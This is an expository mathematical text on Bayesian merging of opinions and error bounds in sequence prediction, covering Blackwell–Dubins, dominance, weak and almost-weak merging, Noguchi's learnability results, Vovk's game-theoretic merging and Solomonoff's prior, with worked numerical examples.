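The uniform prior fails the test for the fair coin, and the same calculation shows that it fails for every other bias. No prior passes the test for every bias. Leike credits this impossibility result to Daniil Ryabko.

For each bias θ between 0 and 1, let A_θ be the event that the proportion of ones tends to θ. The coin of bias θ gives A_θ probability 1, and these events are disjoint because a sequence has at most one limiting proportion. To merge strongly with the coin of bias θ, ξ must give A_θ positive probability. Otherwise ξ gives A_θ probability zero after every string, and its error about the whole future is 1 at every date.

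But only countably many of the events can have positive probability. For each n, at most n of them can have a probability above 1/(n + 1), since the total cannot exceed 1. Every positive probability exceeds 1/(n + 1) for some n, so one can list all the events that have positive probability. Any prior therefore merges strongly with at most countably many of the uncountably many biases.

Letting the forecaster adopt a new measure after a string of probability zero doesn't help. Each new measure also gives positive probability to only countably many of the events, and there are only countably many finite strings, so only countably many events get positive probability from any of them.

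A prior can give positive weight to each coin on a countable list, such as all the coins with rational biases, and it will then merge strongly with every coin on the list. Leike reports a theorem of Ryabko's that if some prior merges strongly with every process in a class, then so does a Bayesian mixture of countably many processes from that class. Someone who wants strong merging therefore has to commit in advance to a countable list, or to processes that differ from listed ones only in ways that preserve absolute continuity.

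### Consensus or polarisation

Absolute continuity may fail only partly, as it does for the two-stage process that selects a coin by a fair toss while the forecaster is certain of bias 2/3. A result called the Lebesgue decomposition separates the part of the true process that the prior covers from the part that it misses. Any μ can be written as

μ = δ μ_a + (1 − δ) μ_s,

where μ_a is absolutely continuous with respect to ξ, μ_s and ξ are mutually singular, and δ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, μ_a is the coin of bias 2/3, μ_s is the coin of bias 1/3, and δ is 1/2.

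Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, prove that if ξ gives positive probability to every finite string that μ does, the distance between the two sets of opinions about the whole future tends to 0 with μ-probability δ and to 1 with μ-probability 1 − δ. Any other behaviour, such as settling at 0.6 or oscillating forever, has μ-probability zero. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the case δ = 1, and its converse also follows, because merging with probability 1 requires δ = 1.

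In the example, the distance after any string equals the true conditional probability that the fair toss selected the coin of bias 1/3. This is 0.001 after 20 ones and 10 zeros, and 0.999 after 10 ones and 20 zeros. The general proof has the same structure. With probability δ the data come from the part the prior covers, and the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. Otherwise they come from the part the prior misses, where some event has probability 1 under μ_s and 0 under ξ, and conditioning on the data changes neither probability.

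Nielsen and Stewart are mainly interested in the consensus reading. If Ann's prior covers only part of Bob's, then Bob, reasoning correctly from his own prior, must give positive probability to their opinions ending up as far apart as possible, even though they see the same evidence. Yet Ann may be certain that they will agree. In the coin example, the person who is sure of bias 2/3 is also sure that the other will come to agree. Nielsen and Stewart stress that they relax the usual assumption only slightly, since the two people may still agree on which finite strings are possible. They take the result as a reason to doubt that shared evidence must bring rational people to agreement.

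"Polarisation" can nevertheless describe a fairly harmless disagreement. The forecaster who errs by 1/(4√t) about a fair coin merges weakly with the truth, but is polarised from it in this sense from the first toss onwards.

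## How many errors a forecaster makes before it converges

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem gives no rate of convergence. Under dominance, where ξ(x) ≥ w · μ(x) for every finite string x, the forecaster's total error over the infinite sequence has a bound that depends only on the constant w. In a Bayesian mixture, w is the prior weight of the true process.

### A bound on the total error

The probability of a string is the product of the successive conditional probabilities of its symbols, so the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) splits into one term for each observation:

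ln [μ(x_1…x_n) / ξ(x_1…x_n)] = Σ ln [μ(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1}) / ξ(x_t | x_1…x_{t−1})].

Now take expected values under μ. Given the earlier observations, the expected value of term t is the relative entropy between the true probabilities for the next symbol and the forecast. Call it r_t. Since μ(x)/ξ(x) never exceeds 1/w, for every n,

E_μ[r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n] = E_μ[ln μ(x_1…x_n)/ξ(x_1…x_n)] ≤ ln(1/w).

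The right-hand side does not depend on n, so the inequality also holds for the infinite sum. Pinsker's inequality says that the squared error of the next forecast, d_1(t)², is at most r_t/2. Therefore

E_μ[d_1(1)² + d_1(2)² + …] ≤ ln(1/w)/2.

This is the bound that Solomonoff stated for his own prior, and Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, derives it for mixtures over any countable class. (The chain-rule step does not use dominance, so a prior whose relative entropy grows slowly enough still has a small average error.)

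Suppose w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Then ln(1/w) is 13.86, and the expected total squared error is at most about 6.9. Each forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most about 693. This bound holds however the observations depend on one another.

The bound can be close to the actual expected total. In the mixture of coins with biases 1/3 and 2/3, where w = 1/2, the bound is 0.347 and the actual expected total is above 0.30.

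The actual total error can be much larger than its expected value. From the expected total, Markov's inequality guarantees only that, with probability 99%, fewer than about 69,300 forecasts are off by more than 0.1. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, report a much better bound from earlier work by Hutter and Andrei Muchnik. It uses the squared Hellinger distance, the sum over symbols of (√μ − √ξ)², which is never smaller than d_1(t)². With probability at least 1 − δ, the sum of these squared distances over all time is at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ). For w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 0.01, the bound is 23.1, so at most about 2,300 forecasts are off by more than 0.1.

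### Wrong guesses about a deterministic sequence

If the true process produces one fixed sequence, a simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses with certainty. Suppose the forecaster always guesses the symbol to which it gives the higher probability. When the guess is wrong, it gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, while the true probability was 1, so the likelihood ratio Y_t falls by at least half. Correct guesses never raise Y_t, and dominance keeps it at or above w. If w = 2⁻²⁰, Y_t can halve at most 20 times, so the forecaster makes at most 20 wrong guesses.

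The same argument gives a better bound on the number of inaccurate forecasts. Each time the forecaster gives the actual symbol a probability below 0.9, Y_t shrinks by a factor of more than 1/0.9. This can happen at most 131 times, because a 132nd would take Y_t below 2⁻²⁰.

No method of guessing can guarantee fewer than 20 errors in general. Hutter considers a class of 2ⁿ sequences in which every binary string of length n begins exactly one sequence. Whatever the forecaster guesses, some sequence in the class has the opposite symbol at each of the first n steps. For n = 20 and equal weights, each sequence has weight 2⁻²⁰, and at least one leads to 20 wrong guesses.

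### Excess errors when the process is random

Any forecaster will almost surely make infinitely many wrong guesses about a fair coin. For random processes, it is therefore more useful to compare the forecaster with someone who knows μ and always guesses the more likely symbol. Let N_ξ and N_μ be the expected numbers of wrong guesses that the forecaster and this person make in the first n steps.

The forecaster does worse only at steps where the two guesses differ. If the more likely symbol has true probability 1/2 + a, guessing the other one raises the chance of an error by 2a. The forecaster makes that guess only if it gave the more likely symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its forecast was off by at least a. A differing guess therefore raises the chance of an error by at most twice the forecast error.

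Many small errors can have a large sum even if their squares have a small one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, if the guesses differ Q times in expectation, the total excess is at most √(2Q ln(1/w)). For binary symbols, exactly one of two differing guesses is wrong, so Q is at most N_ξ + N_μ. Substituting this and solving for N_ξ gives Hutter's bound:

N_ξ − N_μ ≤ 2 ln(1/w) + 2√(N_μ ln(1/w)).

For a coin of bias 2/3 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the informed person makes about 3,333 wrong guesses in 10,000 tosses, and the forecaster makes at most about 458 more. In a million tosses, the forecaster makes at most about 4,330 more wrong guesses than the informed person, or 0.4% of the tosses.

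The same form of bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it also applies to betting. In one of Hutter's examples, a dealer throws one of two dice, chosen by a fixed rule the player doesn't know. One die has two black faces and four white, and the other has the reverse. The player stakes 3 dollars on a colour and receives 5 if it comes up. Someone who knew the rule would gain a third of a dollar per round on average. A player whose prior gives the true rule a weight of 2⁻²⁰ has a positive expected total profit after at most about 4,600 rounds.

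Leike illustrates the square-root term with a fair coin and two people, one who always guesses 0 and one who always guesses 1. After t tosses, their counts of wrong guesses differ by about √(2t/π) on average, or about 80 for 10,000 tosses. Each person is equally likely to be ahead, so the expected excess of one's errors over the other's is zero. The example therefore shows how large chance differences are, but doesn't measure how many extra errors a forecaster makes because it doesn't know μ.

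Nearly fair coins show how these extra errors arise. Hutter takes a class with one process for every string of length n. Each process gives every symbol of its own string a probability slightly above 1/2. With equal weights on all 2ⁿ processes, the mixture forecasts 1/2 at every toss, whatever the earlier tosses were. Suppose n is 10,000, the favoured symbol has probability 0.51, and the true process favours 1 at every toss, while the forecaster breaks ties by guessing 0. Each forecast is off by 0.01, so the total squared error is 1. Under the true process, the forecaster expects to make 5,100 errors, and someone who knows that process expects to make 4,900. A sharper version of the bound, stated in terms of the total squared error, gives exactly this excess of 200.

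The weights in that class shrink as n grows, so the bound in terms of w is useless there. But Hutter also constructs a fixed pair of processes with fixed weights for which the excess still grows as √N_μ divided by ln n. So no general bound based on the weight can grow much more slowly than √N_μ.

The square-root term disappears if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε. Leike shows that the expected excess is then at most ln(1/w)/ε. For the coin of bias 2/3, ε is 1/6, so the forecaster with w = 2⁻²⁰ makes at most about 83 extra wrong guesses in expectation, however many times the coin is tossed.

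| Starting weight of the truth | Expected total squared error | Expected forecasts off by more than 0.1 | Wrong guesses, deterministic sequence | Expected excess wrong guesses, coin of bias 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹ | 0.35 | 35 | 1 | 4 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 6.9 | 693 | 20 | 83 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 347 | 34,657 | 1,000 | 4,159 |

Every entry is an upper limit over the whole infinite sequence. Because the limits depend on the logarithm of the weight, a prior can cover a great many candidates while raising the limits only moderately. If the weights halve with each extra bit of program length, as in Solomonoff's prior, the limits are proportional to the length of the program for the true process.

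### Error counts under absolute continuity alone

Absolute continuity does not give a constant like w, because the likelihood ratio Y_t need not have a positive lower bound that holds for all sequences. Deterministic processes are an exception, because absolute continuity then means that the prior gives the one true sequence a positive probability c, which implies dominance with constant c.

For random processes, Leike proves a bound on the actual numbers of wrong guesses in the first t steps. If the informed person has made E_t of them, then with μ-probability 1 the forecaster's excess is at most

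C · (ln ln t + √(E_t ln ln t)),

where the constant C depends on the sequence.

The proof adapts Miller and Sanchirico's betting argument. Whenever the two guesses differ, whoever is wrong pays the other a dollar. Each bet is fair or favourable to the forecaster under its own probabilities. Under those probabilities, it is therefore certain that the forecaster's losses will not outgrow those of a fair random walk, which the law of the iterated logarithm limits to about √(2m ln ln m) after m bets. By absolute continuity, the same bound holds with probability one under the true process.

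The factor ln ln t is small, about 2.6 at a million steps and 5.4 at 10¹⁰⁰. Any bound on actual counts has to allow for it, even under dominance. In the fair-coin example, both people know the true process exactly, yet the gap between their counts comes close to √(2t ln ln t) infinitely often. Under dominance, one can calculate the limit on the expected excess from w, but under the weaker assumption the constant C is unknown. Neither result implies the other, since one bounds the average excess and the other bounds the excess on almost every sequence.

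*The speed of rational learning* (Sandroni and Smorodinsky, 1999) measures speed by the size of forecast errors. It proves that, under absolute continuity, weak merging occurs at the rate 1/√t "with density one", meaning outside a set of periods whose share tends to zero. Under dominance, this follows from the bound on squared errors. If errors exceeded 1/√t in a fixed share of periods, their squares would sum to infinity, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. For a deterministic sequence, the errors themselves have a finite sum, so the same reasoning gives the faster rate 1/t, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states for Solomonoff's prior.

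Sandroni and Smorodinsky also prove a converse, that weak merging implies absolute continuity if it is fast enough. The threshold rate is 1/t in general and 1/√t under some further conditions. Errors of exactly that order may not be small enough. If the truth is an endless run of ones and the forecaster gives the t-th one a probability of 1 − 1/(t + 1), then Y_t is 1/(t + 1), which tends to zero, so absolute continuity fails. It fails in the same way at the 1/√t threshold for the forecaster who errs by 1/(4√t) about a fair coin.

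### Errors without dates

These counts don't show when the errors occur. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, points out that if the errors shrank steadily, a finite sum of squares would eventually keep them below any fixed multiple of 1/√t. But they need not shrink steadily. For example, if the error is t^(−1/4) when t is a perfect cube and zero at every other toss, the sum of squares is still finite. At toss 1,000,000 that error is 0.032, about thirty times 1/√t.

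A large error can also come after a long perfect record. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, use sequences of l zeros followed by ones forever. Suppose a prior gives weight 1/2 to the all-zeros sequence and 1/(2l(l + 1)) to each sequence that switches after l zeros. After l zeros, the forecaster gives a 1 the probability 1/(l + 1)². If the true sequence switches after a million zeros, the forecaster guesses correctly a million times, with growing confidence, and then gives the next symbol a probability of about one in a trillion. From then on its forecasts are perfect. The forecaster makes only one wrong guess, and the bound allows 40, but the first million symbols are the same as in the all-zeros sequence, so they give no sign of the switch.

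The error bound can be applied from any date onward by replacing the true process's starting weight with its current weight. In the two-coin example, the coin of bias 2/3 has weight 0.999 after 20 ones and 10 zeros. If it is the true coin, the expected total of all future squared errors is below 0.0005, and the chance that any future forecast is off by more than 0.1 is below 5%. The forecaster can do this calculation for each candidate, but it doesn't know which candidate is true. After a million zeros in the switching example, its error will be negligible if the zeros continue forever and almost 1 if they are about to stop.

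Lattimore and colleagues partly fill this gap by showing how the forecaster can compute an upper limit on its current error from the data. The method is simplest for a finite class with equal weights. The forecaster strikes out any candidate whose weight has ever fallen below δ times its starting value. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true process is never struck out, because Y_t has an expected value of 1 and so rarely reaches 1/δ. The upper limit is the largest distance between the forecast and any remaining candidate's probabilities, and it holds at all dates simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ.

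With the two coins and δ = 0.05, the forecaster rules out the coin of bias 1/3 once ones lead zeros by six. If the true bias is 2/3, this takes 18 tosses on average. The forecaster can then say, with 95% reliability, that its next forecast is off by about 0.005. It can also decline to forecast whenever the limit on its error is too high, and Lattimore and colleagues bound the number of times it will need to decline.

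This guarantee covers only the present forecast, because two surviving candidates may agree now and disagree later, which raises the limit again. With infinitely many candidates, the calculation also requires the starting weight of the true process, which the forecaster doesn't know. Lattimore and colleagues suggest assuming a very small weight, but the limit is inversely proportional to the assumed weight, so the forecaster may not have a useful limit for a long time. They also suggest lowering the assumed weight gradually as data accumulate, but leave the analysis to future work.

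## Weak and almost-weak merging without absolute continuity

The bounds in the previous section require the prior to give positive weight to the true process, or at least positive probability to every event that has positive true probability. Near-term forecasts can converge even when neither condition holds. The likelihood ratio Y_t may then tend to zero, and the kind of merging depends on how quickly and how smoothly it falls.

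### Laplace's rule

After h heads in t tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads the probability (h + 1)/(t + 2). The uniform prior over biases gives the same forecasts, and it doesn't merge strongly with any coin. But h/t tends to the true bias by the law of large numbers, so the forecast does too. Laplace's rule therefore merges weakly with every coin, as Leike points out.

The likelihood ratio measures how much worse the rule predicts because it gives the true bias no weight. The rule gives each possible number of heads in n tosses the same probability, 1/(n + 1), and divides it equally among the strings with that number of heads. A particular string with 500 heads in 1,000 tosses therefore has about 1/25 of the probability it has under a fair coin, 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio gives a difference of about 4.7 bits, which is also how much longer the compressed string would be using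 the rule's forecasts instead of the true probabilities. With half heads in a million tosses, the difference is about 9.6 bits.

For large n, the loss after n tosses is about ½ log₂ n − 0.33 bits, so it grows by one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples. The total loss has no upper limit, which is why strong merging fails, but the loss per toss falls from 0.0047 bits at 1,000 tosses to about 0.00001 bits at a million.

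This rate of growth follows from the size of the errors. After t tosses of a fair coin, the forecast is typically off by about 1/(2√t), which adds about 1/(2t) to the relative entropy in natural logarithms. Over n tosses, these terms sum to about ½ ln n.

The rule's errors also show how weak merging differs from strong merging. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the total variation distance between the forecast and the truth is about 0.002 for the next 10 tosses, but about 0.80 for the next 100,000. As data accumulate, the error over any fixed horizon goes to zero, but if the horizon grows as 100 times the number of tosses seen, the error stays near 0.80 even when heads and tails remain balanced.

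### A condition for weak merging

Each observation multiplies the likelihood ratio Y_t by the observed symbol's forecast probability under ξ divided by its true probability under μ. Kalai and Lehrer proved that ξ merges weakly with μ if this factor, Y_{t+1}/Y_t, tends to 1 with μ-probability 1.

To see why, suppose the next-symbol forecast is off by more than ε at infinitely many dates. At each of these dates, one of the two symbols has a true probability that exceeds its forecast by more than ε. If that symbol occurs, the factor is below 1 − ε. The symbol's true probability is above ε each time, so this almost surely happens at infinitely many dates, and the factor cannot tend to 1.

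The converse holds only in part. Weak merging implies that the factor tends to 1 in probability, which means that the chance that it differs from 1 by more than a given tolerance at date t tends to zero as t grows, but large deviations can still recur forever.

Suppose the tosses are independent and a 1 occurs at toss t with probability 1/(t + 1), while the forecaster gives it probability 2⁻ᵗ. The error is below 1/(t + 1), so the forecaster merges weakly. The first million tosses contain about 13 ones on average, but infinitely many ones almost surely occur, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … diverges. Each late 1 multiplies Y_t by a factor close to zero. At toss 20, the true probability of a 1 is 1 in 21 and the forecast is about one in a million. Weak merging limits the difference between the two probabilities but not their ratio, so a forecaster can merge weakly and still misjudge the odds of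 a rare event by a large factor.

### Weak dominance

The prior ξ weakly dominates μ if, with μ-probability 1,

(ln Y_t) / t → 0 as t → ∞.

This means Y_t falls more slowly than any exponential. It also almost surely doesn't grow exponentially, because its expected value is at most 1. Laplace's rule weakly dominates every coin. A forecaster certain of bias 1/3 doesn't weakly dominate the coin of bias 2/3, because Y_t halves about once every three tosses.

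Lehrer and Smorodinsky proved that weak dominance implies almost-weak merging. A short proof uses the affinity ρ_t from Kakutani's criterion, now calculated from the true and forecast probabilities given the tosses so far. Since toss t still multiplies √Y_t by ρ_t on average, the quantity √Y_n / (ρ_1 · … · ρ_n) is a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Taking logarithms and using the fact that −ln ρ_t is at least d_1(t)²/2, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ, at every date n,

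d_1(1)² + … + d_1(n)² ≤ ln(1/Y_n) + 2 ln(1/δ).

Under weak dominance, the right-hand side grows more slowly than n, so the average squared error tends to zero. The average error never exceeds the square root of the average squared error, so it tends to zero too.

For Laplace's rule and a fair coin, ln(1/Y_n) is at most 6.7 after a million tosses. With δ = 0.01, the inequality then implies that, with probability 99%, the total squared error is at most about 15.9, so no more than about 1,590 of the million forecasts are off by more than 0.1.

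In Leike's report of Lehrer and Smorodinsky's converse, almost-weak merging implies weak dominance if ξ gives positive probability to every finite string that μ does and, with μ-probability 1, the factor Y_{t+1}/Y_t eventually stays above some positive number. The second condition limits how much any one late forecast can lower log₂ Y, so bad forecasts that become rare cannot lower it by a fixed average amount per toss. The forecaster that gives a 1 at toss t probability 2⁻ᵗ violates this condition. A 1 at a late toss t lowers log₂ Y by nearly t, an average of nearly one bit per toss so far. Weak dominance therefore fails, even though the forecaster merges weakly.

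A prior also merges almost weakly if the relative entropy grows more slowly than the number of observations, but the converse is false. Suppose a 1 occurs at toss t with probability 2⁻ᵗ, independently of the other tosses, and the forecaster gives it probability 2^(−4ᵗ). The expected number of ones is 1, so almost surely only finitely many occur, and Kakutani's criterion shows that the forecaster merges strongly. Yet the relative entropy is already about 2,000 bits after ten tosses, and it roughly doubles with each further toss. Relative entropy is an average, and here a few very unlikely sequences with enormous losses dominate it.

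### Priors diffused around the truth

Lehrer and Smorodinsky also give a sufficient condition for almost-weak merging that does not require calculating Y_t. A prior merges almost weakly with a process if it is "diffused" around that process, which roughly means that it gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the process, even if it gives none to the process itself.

There is more than one way to define a neighbourhood, but a simple choice is enough to show why the result holds. For ε > 0, let N_ε be the set of processes that, after every history, give each possible next symbol at least e^(−ε) times its true probability. Call a mixture diffused around μ if, for every ε > 0, it gives N_ε a positive total weight w_ε. Over t symbols, a process in N_ε falls behind μ by a factor of at most e^(εt). Therefore, for every string x of length t,

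ξ(x) ≥ w_ε · e^(−εt) · μ(x).

So (ln Y_t)/t is at least −ε + (ln w_ε)/t, and the second term tends to zero. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, ξ weakly dominates μ.

For example, suppose the prior gives positive weight to every coin with a rational bias strictly between 0 and 1, and the true bias is 1/√2, or about 0.70711. One of these coins has bias 0.707, and its log-likelihood falls behind the true coin's by an average of only one bit every 25 million tosses. For closer rational approximations the gap grows even more slowly, though many of them start with much smaller weights. The mixture doesn't merge strongly, because it gives probability zero to the limiting proportion of heads being exactly 1/√2. The argument doesn't require the bias to be computable, which matters for processes outside Solomonoff's class.

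### Dominance that weakens with time

Dominance requires a constant lower bound on Y_t. A natural relaxation lets the bound depend on the length of the string. The prior ξ dominates μ with coefficients f if

ξ(x) ≥ μ(x) / f(t) for every string x of length t.

Laplace's rule dominates every coin with coefficients t + 1. All strings of length t with the same number of heads are equally likely under any coin. If there are C of them, each has a true probability of at most 1/C, while the rule gives each one 1/((t + 1)C).

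The relative entropy over n observations is then at most ln f(n), so the earlier bounds on expected errors hold for the first n steps with ln f(n) in place of ln(1/w). For Laplace's rule and a million tosses, ln f(n) is 13.8, almost the same as ln(1/w) for a mixture that gives the true coin a weight of 2⁻²⁰. The expected number of forecasts off by more than 0.1 in those million tosses is at most about 691. A similar bound holds for the mixture over the whole infinite sequence, but the bound for Laplace's rule keeps growing with the number of tosses and reaches about 1,382 at a trillion.

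If f grows more slowly than any exponential, dominance with coefficients f implies weak dominance and hence almost-weak merging, but not weak merging. The earlier forecaster that is wrong about a fair coin by 1/4 at tosses 2, 4, 8 and so on is a counterexample. Each of these forecasts at most halves Y_t, and at most log₂ t of them occur by toss t, so the forecaster dominates the fair coin with coefficients t. Over a million tosses it loses about 4 bits on average, less than half of what Laplace's rule loses when half the tosses are heads. But Laplace's rule merges weakly and this forecaster doesn't, because the rule's expected loss per toss keeps shrinking while each of the forecaster's errors adds the same expected loss.

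Making f grow more slowly doesn't rule out such lapses. Leike credits Ryabko and Hutter with showing that, for any f that increases to infinity, infinitely many of them can be spaced far enough apart that Y_t never falls below 1/f(t).

Dominance with coefficients can also be too strict a test, because it has to hold on every string. The fair-coin forecaster merges strongly with the earlier process that favours ones until the first 0, but its coefficients must grow as (4/3)ᵗ to cover the infinite run of ones.

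### The speed prior

Time-dependent coefficients arise naturally when a prior takes computing time into account. Solomonoff's prior weights programs by length alone, and no algorithm can compute it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a computable alternative, the speed prior, which also penalises slow programs. Leike analyses a variant by Filan and colleagues:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / (number of steps p takes to print x),

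where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x. No program can print n symbols in fewer than n steps, so the probabilities of all strings of length n add up to at most 1/n. Some probability is therefore lost as strings grow, and the values of S need rescaling before they can serve as ordinary probabilities.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints the true sequence and takes at most n² steps to print the first n symbols. The speed prior gives those symbols a probability of at least 2⁻²⁰/n². By the earlier halving argument, the forecaster makes at most 59 wrong guesses in the first million symbols. This bound rises by six or seven for every tenfold increase in n, whereas without the time penalty it would be 20 for the whole sequence.

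For random processes, the speed prior merges almost weakly with every measure μ whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate to within a constant factor. Over the first n symbols, the expected number of wrong guesses exceeds N_μ, the number expected from someone who knows μ, by at most order ln n + √(N_μ ln n).

The same test applies to practical compression programs such as gzip, which also define forecasts. They don't dominate every computable process, so Leike suggests asking how fast their likelihood ratio falls. A compressor weakly dominates the true process if the number of extra bits it uses per symbol, compared with the ideal length, tends to zero.

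### Which classes one prior can learn

So far the true process has been a single measure, but someone choosing a prior usually has a class of possible processes in mind and wants one prior that works for all of them.

Ryabko showed that countable mixtures are often enough for this purpose. According to Leike, if good predictors exist for a class, even an uncountable one, then a Bayesian mixture of countably many of its members also predicts well asymptotically. For example, Laplace's rule averages over uncountably many coin biases, but a mixture of coins with rational biases also merges almost weakly with every coin of bias strictly between 0 and 1. The result concerns the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the mixture learns as quickly as the predictor it replaces.

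Noguchi describes a more restrictive result of Ryabko's for strong merging. Suppose one prior merges strongly with every process in a class and gives positive probability to every finite string that any of these processes can produce. Then the class has a countable subset that comes arbitrarily close to every member in total variation distance over the whole future. The class of all coins has no such subset, because coins with different biases are at distance 1 from each other.

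Noguchi characterises exactly which classes a single prior can learn in the weaker senses. The main concept is a conditioning rule, which sorts all finite histories into finitely many groups, for example by their last two symbols. A rule approximates a process to within ε if any two histories in the same group have next-symbol probabilities that differ by at most ε. A family of rules eventually generates a process if, for every ε > 0, some rule in the family approximates the process to within ε from some date on, along almost every sequence.

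Noguchi proved that one prior can merge weakly with every process in a class if and only if some countable family of rules eventually generates them all. For almost-weak merging, the rules only have to approximate each process in a share of periods that tends to one. The class itself can be uncountable. A single rule that puts all histories in one group generates every i.i.d. coin-tossing process, and the rules based on the last k symbols, for k = 1, 2, 3, …, generate the Markov processes of every finite order.

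To show that no prior can learn more than this, we sort histories by an arbitrary prior's next-symbol forecasts, rounded to the nearest 1/n. Doing this for every positive integer n gives a countable family of rules. If the prior merges weakly with a process, its forecasts eventually come close to the true probabilities. Histories with nearly the same forecast then have nearly the same true probabilities, so the family eventually generates the process.

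In the other direction, Noguchi constructs a prior that learns every process generated by a given countable family. The prior starts with a coarse rule for grouping histories and forecasts each symbol by its past frequency in the current group. Once a group has enough observations, the prior switches to a finer rule, using the old frequencies as a starting point. If the coarse rule already describes the process well, those frequencies are also right for the finer groups, so switching doesn't make the forecasts worse.

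Noguchi's formula requires enough observations that the probability of misleading frequencies falls exponentially from one rule to the next. For binary data and rules based on the last k symbols, each group contains the histories that share their last k symbols. The formula requires 138 observations in a group before the prior moves from four symbols to five, and 1,043 before it moves from nine to ten. There are 512 groups at nine symbols, so reaching the ten-symbol rule in all of them takes more than half a million observations.

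The theorem doesn't show whether the learnable classes are large. Noguchi shows that, for any countable family of rules, every process can be approximated arbitrarily well on finite strings both by processes that the family eventually generates and by processes that it doesn't. Membership in the class therefore depends on a process's long-run behavior, and knowing the approximate probabilities of finitely many strings is never enough to determine it.

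### Merging on a single sequence

All these results allow exceptions on a set of sequences with probability zero, and they assume that a measure generates the data. *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability* (Vovk, 2008) removes both features by replacing the true process with a betting game.

Two forecasters announce probabilities for each observation before it occurs. Each faces a sceptic who starts with a capital of 1, bets at odds that the forecaster considers fair, and never risks more than the current capital. A sceptic becoming very rich is evidence against the forecaster they bet against.

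The sceptics can coordinate their bets so that at least one of them makes money whenever the forecasters disagree. Let p and q be the probabilities the two forecasters give a symbol, and let ρ be the affinity between their distributions over symbols. If the symbol occurs, the first sceptic's capital is multiplied by √(q/p)/ρ and the second's by √(p/q)/ρ. The product of their capitals is therefore multiplied by 1/ρ², whichever symbol occurs.

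Suppose the forecasters give heads the probabilities 1/2 and 3/4. Heads multiplies the first sceptic's capital by 1.268 and the second's by 0.845, and tails multiplies them by 0.732 and 1.464. Either way, the product of the two capitals grows by about 7.2%. After 100 such tosses, whatever the sequence of outcomes, the product has grown more than 1,000-fold, so at least one sceptic has multiplied the starting capital by more than 30.

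More generally, if the sum of 1 − ρ_t is infinite on a sequence, the sceptics can ensure that at least one of them becomes infinitely rich. Vovk proves this and a partial converse, assuming that the second forecaster never gives probability zero to an event that the first considers possible. The partial converse is that if the sum is finite and the second sceptic becomes infinitely rich, the first sceptic also has a strategy that makes it infinitely rich. So if no strategy can make the first sceptic infinitely rich, the second forecaster withstands all such bets exactly when the sum is finite.

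This is a version of Kakutani's criterion that applies to forecasters who learn and holds for each sequence separately. It also covers forecasters who announce one probability at a time without having a complete prior. When the first forecaster knows μ and the second uses ξ, the first sceptic's capital is the martingale used above to prove that weak dominance implies almost-weak merging.

### From the likelihood ratio to the kind of merging

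The table lists what each kind of behaviour of Y_t guarantees. A forecaster can do better than its row guarantees, as the forecaster that underestimates rare ones does.

| Behaviour of Y_t | Name of the condition | Merging guaranteed | Next-symbol errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y_t ≥ c > 0 on every string | dominance | strong | expected total squared error at most ½ ln(1/c) |
| Y_t does not tend to zero, with μ-probability 1 | absolute continuity | strong | total squared error finite on almost every sequence, with no limit known in advance |
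| Y_{t+1}/Y_t → 1, with μ-probability 1 | Kalai and Lehrer's condition | weak | each error tends to zero, at no guaranteed rate |
| Y_t ≥ 1/f(t) on every string, with (ln f(t))/t → 0 | dominance with subexponential coefficients | almost weak | expected total squared error over n steps at most ½ ln f(n) |
| (ln Y_t)/t → 0, with μ-probability 1 | weak dominance | almost weak | average error tends to zero, and so does the excess of wrong guesses per step |
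| Y_t > 0 but may fall exponentially | local absolute continuity | none | errors may never shrink |

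## Solomonoff's guarantee for computable processes

Solomonoff's prior, M, dominates every computable measure, so someone who uses it needs to assume only that some program could compute the true probabilities.

### Programs fed with coin tosses

M(x) is the probability that the output of a monotone machine begins with x when its input bits are fair coin tosses. A monotone machine reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time, and it never erases what it has written.

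Here is the calculation for a very small machine. If its input begins with 0, the machine copies the rest of the input to the output. If the input begins with 10, it prints ones forever, and if the input begins with 11, it prints a single 1 and then nothing. The output begins with 1 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/4. It begins with 11 with probability 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, and with 10 with probability 1/8.

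These last two probabilities add up to 1/2, not 3/4, because the input 11, which has probability 1/4, produces no second symbol. A semimeasure is a function ν that can lose probability in this way, so that ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1). After a 1, the small machine's forecasts are 1/2 for another 1 and 1/6 for a 0, and the remaining 1/3 is the probability of no further symbol.

M uses a universal machine, whose input consists of a code for some monotone machine followed by input for that machine. No code is the beginning of another code. Coin tosses produce a given code of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), so

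M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ_i) · λ_i(x),

where ℓ_i is the length of machine i's code and λ_i(x) is the probability that machine i, fed with coin tosses, prints something beginning with x. M is therefore a Bayesian mixture.

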